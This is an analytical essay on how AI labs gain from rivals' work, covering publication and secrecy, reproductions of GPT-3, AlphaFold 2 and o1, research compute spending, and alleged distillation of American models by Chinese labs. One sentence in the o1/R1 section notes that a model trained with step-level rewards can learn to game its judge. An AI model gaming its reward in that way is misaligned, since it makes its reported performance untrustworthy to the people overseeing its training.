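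OpenAI had the largest known training run. It had overtaken Google in scale while building on a design that Google had published. This is one of the best examples of a spillover helping a follower pass the leader.

Compute was just as important. Cottier and colleagues found that OpenAI's largest training run grew about a millionfold in six years, or tenfold a year. Google's grew about ten-millionfold in eleven years, or a little over fourfold a year. Anyone could read Google's papers, but very few readers could increase their compute as fast as OpenAI did.

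The count can't measure how much labs were hiding, because a method that a lab kept secret wouldn't appear in it. It also gives the transformer no more weight than a minor adjustment. The count is also out of date. Chinese companies such as Tencent and Baidu had much less influence than American ones on most of the study's measures, but DeepSeek and Moonshot only started in 2023.

By then the leading American labs were already disclosing less. OpenAI had published the size of GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, but its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training compute and data. Azoulay and colleagues cite a 2023 index that scored ten leading models on 100 indicators of transparency. The best model scored 54 percent and the median was 37 percent. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay strategically important papers on generative AI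 by six months, which is longer than Kimi K3.1 Pro's whole lag.

Chinese labs have tended to publish more. DeepSeek described its GRPO training method in a 2024 paper, and in January 2025 it released the weights of its R1 model and explained how it had trained it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is also an open-weight model. But a lab that releases a model's weights can still withhold the training data, its data-cleaning methods and much of the engineering.

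If leaders publish little and followers publish a lot, papers now help the leaders more than they used to. An American lab can test DeepSeek's methods on far more chips than DeepSeek can, while DeepSeek has to learn the American lab's methods some other way. In the small model, this raises the leader's gain from spillovers (k) and lowers the follower's (s). Followers can still learn from one another's papers, so openness among Chinese labs may partly make up for American labs' secrecy.

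A company can also have business reasons to give its work away. Azoulay and colleagues suggested that a single "rogue" technology giant might release its models to weaken competitors, attract researchers or improve its other products. They had Meta in mind, but Moonshot now leads in open-weight models.

### Patents, secrecy and other ways to protect a lead

Patents did little to stop imitation in most of the industries that Mansfield and colleagues studied. Rivals copied 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years. The firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by about 30 percent for prescription drugs, but only about 10 percent for chemicals and 7 percent for electronics and machinery. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper and faster, because the firm would have had to reveal how the product worked.

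Azoulay and colleagues expect patents to be of little use for AI models as well. Much of the research may count as abstract ideas, which are hard to patent, and the field moves faster than patent examiners do. They compare such patents to lottery tickets, which may be worth buying even though most will prove worthless. Lawyers cited in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say companies turn to trade-secret suits partly because legal protection is scarce. xAI's defeat shows that such suits can be hard to win.

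Secrecy works better for now, but Azoulay and colleagues don't expect it to keep new competitors out for long. They expect *complementary assets* to matter more in the end. They take this concept from the economist David Teece (1986), and it covers the other things a company needs to turn an idea into a successful product. For AI they list six: compute, the ability to serve models to users, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data, and the data that comes from having many users. A rival can't get any of these by reading a paper. Meta, for example, planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, at a retail price of roughly $10 billion, and would still control them even if it gave away every model it trained on them.

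Some historical cases suggest that companies can keep their lead even when competitors understand their technology. Google's search engine and Amazon's store both used technology that competitors understood well. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market for synthetic insulin more than two decades after their patents on its formulation expired.

A leaked Google memo from May 2023, "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI", took the opposite view, arguing that outside developers would beat the big labs because improving open models was quickly becoming cheaper. So far each side has been partly right. Only a few American companies are at the frontier, as Azoulay and colleagues would expect. But open-weight models follow within months, which is hard to reconcile with their view that newcomers would mostly have to build applications on the leaders' models.

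Separating capability from income resolves part of the disagreement. A well-known brand and a large customer base help a company earn money from a model that others can match, but they don't stop others from matching it. This may also be why firms keep innovating when rivals can copy them at two-thirds of the cost. Most of the innovators in Mansfield's sample expected to profit even after imitators appeared. Compute protects both capability and income, since a lab needs it to train a model and to serve each customer.

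Having customers could come to protect a lab's lead in capability too, if the lab learns enough from how people use its models (the effect β in Sytsma's model). Nobody outside the labs knows how much usage data helps, but DeepSeek got close to OpenAI before it had many users of its own.

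## Cases in which one lab reproduced another's breakthrough

DeepSeek is the best-known lab to have come close to matching a rival's breakthrough soon after its announcement, but there are earlier cases. Such cases are more direct evidence about AI than patents or surveys, because we can often tell what the follower knew, what it had to work out for itself and how close it got.

### GPT-3

When OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, it published the model's design and training settings but not the trained model or the code. Ben Cottier traced what other labs did next in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study for Rethink Priorities. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the announcement, though it wasn't trying to copy GPT-3 exactly. Meta was the first lab to succeed at that, with OPT-175B, which it released after 23 months. Cottier's cost estimates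 for the two models are rough, and some could easily be off by a factor of two.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of the project, up to a trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

Meta's final run cost about a seventh as much as OpenAI's. Much of the saving probably came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient, rather than from anything Meta had learned from OpenAI. Cottier estimates that publishing all the settings of such a model saves a lab copying it only about 8 percent of its total compute, with a plausible range of 1 to 20 percent.

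OpenAI's settings also left much for other labs to work out. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report that they largely followed OpenAI's choices and trained on 992 chips. Over two months, hardware failures forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. Training also became unstable several times, and they had to return to an earlier saved copy and continue with smaller adjustments at each step. They tried a different training algorithm partway through, but progress stalled and they switched back. The finished model roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 tasks and did worse on 3.

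The project took 78 of the roughly 700 days between GPT-3's announcement and OPT's, and about four more months passed between the end of training and the release. Most of the lag therefore came before Meta started, and it reflects Meta's priorities and the falling price of compute more than how hard GPT-3 was to copy.

EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, also tried to copy GPT-3. Its largest model had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. It could read the same paper as Meta, but it depended on donated compute. Cottier concluded that access to compute was the main obstacle for most followers, and expertise was the second. He was 85 percent confident that no university group, very small company or government lab had built a comparable model on its own in the two years after GPT-3.

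Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips. According to Rethink Priorities, they hadn't realized how useful a model like GPT-3 would be, or how predictably language models would improve as they got bigger. They could learn this from OpenAI's results without copying anything.

### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, this time keeping the details secret. That September the model still had a clear technological lead. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, according to Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*. (The 16 presumably include OpenAI itself.)

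On this leaderboard, people compare two models' answers to the same request without knowing which model wrote which. The difference between two models' ratings gives the chance that people will prefer the first model's answer:

1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

Grok-2, which xAI released 17 months after Elon Musk founded the company, had a rating of 1290, compared with 1186 for the original GPT-4. By the rating formula, people would prefer Grok-2's answer to GPT-4's about 65 percent of the time. But OpenAI's best model had reached 1340 by then, and people would prefer its answer to Grok-2's 57 percent of the time.

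Korinek and Vipra take xAI's rise as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can enter the market. It doesn't show that a lab with little compute can. The case is also weak evidence of copying. Chips got cheaper in those 20 months and researchers published many improvements, so several labs would probably have reached GPT-4's level even if nothing had leaked from OpenAI. Nobody outside the labs knows how much each of them rediscovered, or how much compute they used in total.

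### AlphaFold 2

The evidence is much better for AlphaFold 2, because the followers wrote down what they knew at the start. DeepMind won a contest in predicting protein shapes, called CASP14, with it in late 2020 and gave only an outline of the method at the conference. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five ideas they took from that outline:

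- The network starts from the sequences of many related proteins, not from statistics that researchers have computed from them.
- It uses attention, the mechanism behind the transformer, to relate distant parts of a protein to each other.
- It works on the sequence and on a map of distances within the protein side by side, passing information back and forth.
- It then adjusts the three-dimensional coordinates directly, in a way that doesn't depend on how the protein is turned.
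- Training adjusts every part of the network together, based on errors in the final coordinates.

The outline didn't cover how to fit these ideas together. Baek and colleagues tried many ways of passing information between the parts of the network, and found one that clearly beat their own contest entry. They then added a third track, absent from AlphaFold 2, that works on the three-dimensional coordinates at the same time as the other two. They published the result, RoseTTAFold, in July 2021, about seven months after the contest.

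Reading from a chart, Epoch AI puts RoseTTAFold's average score on the contest's proteins at 80.3 and AlphaFold 2's at 90.2, where 100 is a perfect match. It also estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ operations to train and AlphaFold 2 about twice as many. That comparison is shaky because the RoseTTAFold estimate implies a top speed of about 30 trillion operations a second for each of the 64 chips. Those chips can run about four times faster on the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of a neural network's computation. If Baek and colleagues made good use of that extra speed, RoseTTAFold may have needed more compute than AlphaFold 2.

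Baek and colleagues suggest several reasons why their system fell short. Their chips had too little memory for bigger models, and DeepMind may have made better design choices. DeepMind had also used several chips for days on a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one chip after an initial database search. This last explanation now looks less likely, because *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* reports that DeepMind could later leave out much of the repeated computation with almost no loss of accuracy.

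DeepMind published the full AlphaFold 2 method on the same day as RoseTTAFold came out, and another group then rebuilt the system from that description. On 90 proteins and parts of proteins from the next contest, the rebuilt version scored 73.8 and the original 74.6, according to *OpenProteinSet*. However, the group used DeepMind's trained model to produce some of its training data, because doing everything from scratch would have cost too much. The earlier comparison with RoseTTAFold used different proteins and a different score, but an outline seems to have been enough for followers to achieve most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and a full description enough to nearly match it.

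Epoch AI calls the followers a small team of academics, which is true, but their laboratory had come second to DeepMind in the contest. Thousands of people heard DeepMind's outline or read about it, and the group that made the most of it was the one that already knew the most, as Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity would lead us to expect.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, and that the model did better when it had longer to think. OpenAI kept the details secret and hid the raw chains of thought from users.

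DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI previewed o1. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1's scores were close to o1's. R1 scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition, where o1 scored 79.2 percent, and 71.5 percent on a set of hard science questions, where o1 scored 75.7 percent.

DeepSeek still had to find a method that worked, and it reported two that didn't. One was to reward the model for each good step in its reasoning. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's report, says DeepSeek dropped this method because steps are hard to define, their correctness is hard to judge, and the model can easily learn to game the judge. The other was tree search, in which a program explores many possible continuations, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did with moves in Go. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that text has vastly more possible continuations than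 a board game, and DeepSeek struggled to train a second model to judge which ones were promising. It had more success with a simpler method, large-scale trial and error without worked examples of reasoning to start from.

An outside team tried similar approaches. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) covers its work from o1's release to 8 October that year, and its main attempt combined rewards for each step with trees of possible reasoning. A month later, in *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024), the team described a "shortcut" of training on a stronger model's outputs. A lab can use this shortcut to match o1 on a test without working out how OpenAI trained o1, so models trained this way shouldn't count as rediscoveries.

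Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and its speculative figure for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵. Both totals include the model that the lab started from. The figure for o1 is mostly a guess about GPT-4o, because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on that earlier model and that the reasoning training added little. The tenfold difference therefore suggests that DeepSeek's starting model took much less compute to train. That has little to do with how DeepSeek learned to make models reason, so the difference does not measure the compute it saved by copying.

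Anthropic may also have reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Epoch AI reports this as hearsay that its author finds plausible, and no public document confirms it. Anthropic's first public reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, five months after o1. The earlier reproduction could still have happened, since getting a method to work in the lab takes much less work than finishing a product.

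### What it is worth to know that something works

The followers in these cases learned different amounts from the leaders, and an example shows how much each kind of knowledge can save. Suppose a lab has ten ideas for building a reasoning model, each of which costs $10 million to test, and believes there is a 20 percent chance that one of the ten works. It tests them one at a time and stops when one succeeds.

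| What the lab knows | Average cost of the search |
|---|---|
| Nothing from outside | $91 million |
| One of the ten works | $55 million |
| It is one of a particular five | $30 million |
| Which one it is | $10 million |

If success is worth $200 million, a lab with no news from outside won't start the search, because a 20 percent chance of success is worth only $40 million. Once a rival has shown that one of the ten works, the search is worthwhile, even if coming second halves the prize.

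A lab that hears of a rival's breakthrough learns that the result is possible, but not which method to try. Knowing this saves money by removing the possibility that every method it tries will fail, and it makes managers willing to pay for the search. Google and DeepMind seem to have gained from GPT-3 mainly in this way. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up its followers, ahead of donated compute and free software tools. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 brought Google's and DeepMind's work on large language models forward by six months, though he thinks anything from 1 to 18 months is plausible.

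RoseTTAFold is closer to the third row, since the outline ruled out many designs. DeepSeek is between the second and third rows. It knew that reinforcement learning had worked for o1, but nothing OpenAI had announced ruled out tree search or rewards for each step, so DeepSeek spent money testing both. It then published its failures, which saved other labs some of that expense, though a lab with more compute or a better idea might still get tree search to work.

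A follower can also wait until someone releases a whole model. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, an essay from early 2026, reports conversations with people at Chinese labs and American AI companies in China. One of them said people in their organization believed that months of experiments could turn out worse than waiting for DeepSeek's next open-weight model. The essay also cites a person at a frontier lab who said Zhipu AI and Moonshot had built recent models on DeepSeek's. These claims are unverified, and the essay adds that Zhipu and Moonshot have done a lot of their own engineering, including new systems for reinforcement learning.

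### Why the successes can mislead

The four to seven months that copying took in these cases is not a reliable estimate for capable followers in general, because labs seldom announce that they tried to copy something and failed. If twenty labs tried to reproduce o1 and four managed it within six months, we would hear about the four and very little about the other sixteen. Cottier's study is unusual in naming a failure. He knew of only two explicit attempts to copy GPT-3, and one of them failed. Lists of breakthroughs also leave out any valuable trick that no rival has ever guessed.

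The followers may also have been working on the same idea already. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that colleagues there had begun to scale up language models soon after Irving joined in October 2019, well before OpenAI announced GPT-3, and that GPT-3 then gave the work an organizational push. DeepSeek had also worked on reinforcement learning for reasoning, and had described its GRPO training method months before o1 came out. A lab that seems to have copied a result in four months may therefore have been working towards it for two years. Cottier thinks that if OpenAI had published nothing, someone else would have discovered GPT-3's abilities, or the scaling trends behind them, about six months later. If that's right, much of the apparent spillover in the GPT-3 case is labs reaching the same result separately at slightly different times.

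The lag between GPT-3 and Gopher also depends on which dates one uses, because OpenAI held back its GPT-3 paper by about four months and DeepMind held back its Gopher paper by about nine. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 had finished training by October 2019.

| From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's announcement, May 2020 | Gopher's completion, December 2020 | 7 months |
| GPT-3's completion, October 2019 | Gopher's completion, December 2020 | 14 months |
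| GPT-3's announcement, May 2020 | Gopher's announcement, December 2021 | 19 months |

The first row is the best guide to how quickly DeepMind could respond to the news, and the second row to how far behind it was. An outsider following the announcements would have seen only the third. OpenAI probably also had o1 for some time before September 2024, so DeepSeek was really more than four months behind.

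Even a lab that learned a rival's whole method on the day of release would have to train a model. Epoch AI assumes this takes three months, during which the leader keeps advancing. It estimates that training times for leading language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run that took one month in early 2022 would take nearly four in early 2026.

This argument is strong for methods that change how a lab trains a model from scratch, but weaker for reasoning, which labs can add to a model they already have. DeepSeek could move quickly in late 2024 partly because it had a good model ready to train further. A follower with an up-to-date base model can therefore probably copy some breakthroughs in weeks, but would have to wait for its next big training run to copy others.

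### The experiments that followers still pay for

If copying saved followers most of the work of discovery, they should spend little on experiments and put most of their compute into final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026) checked this in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* for MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

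| Lab and period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Other research compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Zhipu AI, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

Both followers spent several times more on everything else than on final runs. Most of that presumably went on experiments, but it also includes producing training data and training unreleased models. Epoch AI rightly infers that spillovers don't eliminate the cost of experiments, but they could still have reduced it a lot. If OpenAI's $9.40 is what a lab needs with nobody ahead to copy, MiniMax spent 64 percent less and Zhipu AI 24 percent less.

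On the same assumption, MiniMax used 42 percent as much total research compute as OpenAI for a given amount of final training, and Zhipu AI used 78 percent as much. Those figures fall on either side of the 65 percent that Mansfield and colleagues found for imitators in other industries, but the match may well be a coincidence, because the comparison covers only three labs and has wide margins of error.

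MiniMax's number is especially uncertain because one video model, Hailuo 02, may account for a large part of its final training. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share spent on final runs to about 12 percent, close to Zhipu AI's. Denain and Wu note that this is an underestimate, because they couldn't also exclude the experiments behind those models. The figures are also shares of spending, not of computing operations. Labs tend to use their chips less efficiently in experiments than in final runs, so experiments make up a smaller share of operations than of spending.

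A follower can have good reasons to keep experimenting even when it learns a lot from others. It has to test what it hears, as DeepSeek did with o1, and adapt it to its own chips and data. It may also be trying to invent something itself. So a high share of spending on experiments doesn't prove that little knowledge reaches followers.

A lab with less compute can only partly make up for it by devoting a larger share to final training runs. If a lab had a tenth of OpenAI's research compute and divided it as MiniMax does, its final training runs could be about a quarter as large as OpenAI's. If it divided its compute as Zhipu AI does, they would be about an eighth as large.

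## Training on a rival model's outputs

A follower can avoid some of those experiments through distillation. An outsider can usually distill only in a looser sense, by training on text the leader's model generates.

### Strict and loose distillation

In distillation in the strict sense, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to all possible answers, not just the most likely one. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced the name and the general method.

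Suppose a language model has to continue the sentence "The capital of Australia is". It gives every possible next word a score z and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of word i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Imagine that only three words are possible:

| Word | Teacher | Teacher at T = 2 | Student |
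|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Sydney | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Melbourne | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Training adjusts the student to lower a loss. If p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, the loss at the normal temperature is

−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = −(0.90 ln 0.60 + 0.08 ln 0.30 + 0.02 ln 0.10) = 0.60

The loss can fall to 0.38 if the student matches the teacher exactly. Hinton and colleagues raise the temperature of both models during training so that unlikely answers count for more, because those answers contain a lot of information. An image model may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance it gives to a carrot.

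In one experiment in "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network", a small network made 146 errors on a test of handwritten digits and a larger one made 67. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, a method called distillation, its errors fell to 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the examples used for distillation. After they corrected the small network's bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test, although it had never seen one in training. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

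With text alone, a follower sees only the word the teacher wrote, so its loss is −ln q for that word, which is 0.51 for Canberra and 1.20 for Sydney. If the follower could ask the same question thousands of times, its average loss would again be 0.60. Text can therefore convey the same information as the probabilities, but it takes far more answers.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open-weight model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to their models don't reveal the information that strict distillation needs. Some also hide part of the text their models generate. OpenAI hid o1's raw chains of thought from the start, and Google later began hiding Gemini's, which Lambert thinks was probably out of fear of distillation.

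### What a follower can skip

Most spillovers give the follower a method, or a hint of one, that it still has to make work, as DeepSeek did after o1. Training on a rival model's answers is different because the follower gets the results of the leader's method. It can train on a million good solutions to programming problems, for example, without knowing how the leader's model learned to write them.

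A lab still needs absorptive capacity to learn from a rival's outputs. Lambert notes that outputs from a strong teacher model sometimes make the student model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict, so the lab needs experiments to learn which answers to use and how to mix them with its other data. But it can skip much of the work of developing the teacher's skill from scratch.

Unlike the other channels, this one comes close to transferring compute, because the leader's chips produce the follower's training data. A lab with enough chips could produce such data itself. Lambert argues that for a lab that has money but can't buy more chips, paying for another company's answers is one of the few ways to get more compute. The lab may pay the normal price for each answer, but the leaders' terms of service have long forbidden using the answers to build a competing model.

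Distillation also favors followers more than other spillovers do. Any lab can read a paper, but a leader has less to gain from training on a weaker model's outputs than a follower has from training on a stronger model's. In the small model of a leader and a follower, distillation therefore adds more to the follower's speed (s) than to the leader's (k).

Some knowledge also flows from Chinese labs to American ones. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open-weight models. Epoch AI mentions, without endorsing, suggestions that Anthropic has trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

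A student model can surpass its teacher, because a lab can discard the teacher's wrong answers and then train the student further by trial and error. Lambert notes that a Claude Sonnet model was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. Still, a follower that only imitates public models will usually stay behind the labs that make them.

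### Qwen models trained on DeepSeek's examples

DeepSeek ran the best-known test of distillation with its own data. When it released R1, it also fine-tuned four sizes of Alibaba's existing Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems. An earlier version of R1 answered each problem several times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct answers. The other 200,000 or so examples covered tasks such as writing and factual questions.

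The examples averaged 5,355 tokens (words or pieces of words) and totaled 4.3 billion. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, creating them cost about $10,000 in computing, while all of R1's reasoning training cost $294,000. Neither figure includes the cost of training the base model.

The table gives the distilled models' scores as Epoch AI lists them. AIME and MATH are sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of hard science questions. The last two rows show OpenAI models that DeepSeek used for comparison.

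| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| o1-mini | Undisclosed | 63.6% | 90.0% | 60.0% |
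| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

Four months after OpenAI released o1-mini, the 32-billion-parameter model beat it on all three tests. Even the smallest model beat GPT-4o at mathematics, but it was far behind GPT-4o on the science questions, scoring only 9 points above the 25 percent that guessing would give.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of size, because DeepSeek built the two smallest models on versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialized in mathematics and the two larger ones on general versions. The specialization probably helped the small models on MATH and may have hurt them on GPQA.

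For small models, distillation also worked better than reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. In early experiments, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on the AIME math benchmark. It later applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. In a report that *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* quotes, DeepSeek concluded that small models trained this way might not even match distilled ones.

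Epoch AI describes this experiment in a note as strict distillation, with access to the teacher's probabilities. That appears to be a mistake, because *DeepSeek-R1* describes ordinary fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples and doesn't mention output probabilities. DeepSeek had also filtered the examples, which came from an earlier version of R1 and from its V3 model, not from the finished R1.

The correction makes the experiment more relevant to rivals because it shows how much a student model can learn from text alone. But the text included full chains of thought, which a lab training on a closed model's outputs may not be able to see.

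### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI estimates, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a model of given ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. From the Qwen results, it infers that distillation reduced pre-training compute several-fold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. Its author found this large difference suspicious, so the essay also looks for cases in which a model kept about 95 percent of the original's performance across many subjects.

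Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI also used distillation to make its "mini" models from larger ones. Epoch AI guesses from their speed that the mini models have several times fewer parameters than the originals, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time.

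Training compute is roughly proportional to active parameters times training tokens. Olmo 3 was trained on fewer tokens and the mini models had fewer parameters, so each case suggests a several-fold saving in compute. Nobody knows whether a lab could get both savings at once.

The Qwen results are weaker evidence of a broad saving than they first seem. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 97 percent of R1's score on MATH, 91 percent on AIME and 87 percent on GPQA, so it missed the 95 percent standard on two of the three tests, even though it needs almost as much compute per token as R1. Alibaba had also already paid for the pre-training. Distillation replaced the search for a reasoning method and the reinforcement learning, which for R1 cost much less than the base model.

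Tests can make a distilled model look better than it is. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 90.0 percent on MATH, close to o1's 96.4 percent, but on a test of factual recall it scored 7.0 percent to o1's 47.0 percent. A follower that distills mainly to do well on popular benchmarks may be further behind in ordinary use than its scores suggest. Lambert thinks Chinese labs' approach to benchmarks makes the labs look a little closer to the frontier than they are.

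Epoch AI notes that leaders can also keep their best models private. Some forms of distillation are also hard to do from outside the lab. For example, Meta trained some of its Llama 4 models alongside a much larger model that was still being trained, so the smaller models were trained on as much data as the large one.

The most important limit is that distillation doesn't help equally with everything a lab uses compute for. Let f be the share of the work that distillation makes cheaper, and k how many times cheaper it becomes. The overall saving is then

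1 / (1 − f + f/k)

| Share of the work that distillation helps with | Overall saving if that work becomes 4 times cheaper | Overall saving if that work becomes free |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 3.1 times | 10 times |

To make up for a tenfold gap in compute, distillation would have to replace at least 90 percent of the leader's work, even if distilling itself took no compute. That seems unlikely for a lab that still has to pre-train a base model and run its own reinforcement learning. A several-fold saving is plausible if distillation replaces a large share of the work, but none of Epoch AI's examples measures that share. If it is half, the saving is less than twofold, however good the teacher model is.

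### Accusations and replies

Around the release of R1 in early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of violating its terms in more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of distilling Claude and attributed a far larger campaign to Alibaba.

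| Lab | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers for reinforcement learning, replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Work as an agent, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, use of tools |
| Alibaba | 151 million | Reasoning |

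Google has condemned such campaigns too, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which gives no volumes for Google or OpenAI.

The amount of data depends on the length of the exchanges. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each and estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. By comparison, the whole fine-tuning data set for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion tokens. If its exchanges were the same length, Alibaba would have collected 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, a tenth to a quarter as much text as DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. But Alibaba's exchanges may have been much shorter, and nobody outside the company knows how many of the answers it used.

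Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude were too few to matter. He is probably right that they added little, because DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model by then and used some of the exchanges only to have Claude grade answers. But the exchanges would total between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens on his assumption about their length, not far below the 4.3 billion used to turn the Qwen models into good reasoners.

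American agencies went further than Anthropic. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu AI of extracting "billions of tokens" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024. The agencies allege, for example, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, not a supplement to it.

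The published part of the case doesn't establish how important distillation was. The agencies infer its importance from its scale and sophistication, and "billions of tokens" could mean one data set the size of DeepSeek's or a hundred of them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) similarly says that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much distillation matters across China's AI industry. The agencies' list of models that DeepSeek allegedly used for R1 and V3 includes Claude 3.7, which Anthropic released a month after R1, so the list must refer partly to later versions of DeepSeek's models.

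DeepSeek responds in *DeepSeek-R1* that it pre-trained the base model for R1 only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly, but denies adding such answers on purpose in the last phase of pre-training. This reply covers only the base model. DeepSeek says the examples for later training came mainly from its own models. Outsiders can't check either claim without the data.

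Some evidence comes from outside the companies in dispute. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs to train domestic ones. Others have compared the words and phrases that different models overuse. Epoch AI says one could conclude from these comparisons that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's, but its author isn't sure how much weight they deserve. A model could also pick up phrases that another model overuses from the web. Overall, there is strong evidence that Chinese labs train on American models' outputs, but only weak evidence about how much they gain from it.

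In 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memo on distillation, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to address it. In September the agencies urged AI companies to watch for suspicious use, share information with one another and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the answers would be less useful for training. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China had threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

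### How much of Chinese progress depends on it

Anthropic's paper *2028* argues that Chinese labs have stayed close to the frontier only because of their talent, their access to American chips through gaps in export controls, and distillation. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they cut off both the chips and the distillation, compared with at least several months in May 2026. The paper cites a former ByteDance researcher who said Chinese labs use distillation as a shortcut to avoid investing in their own data.

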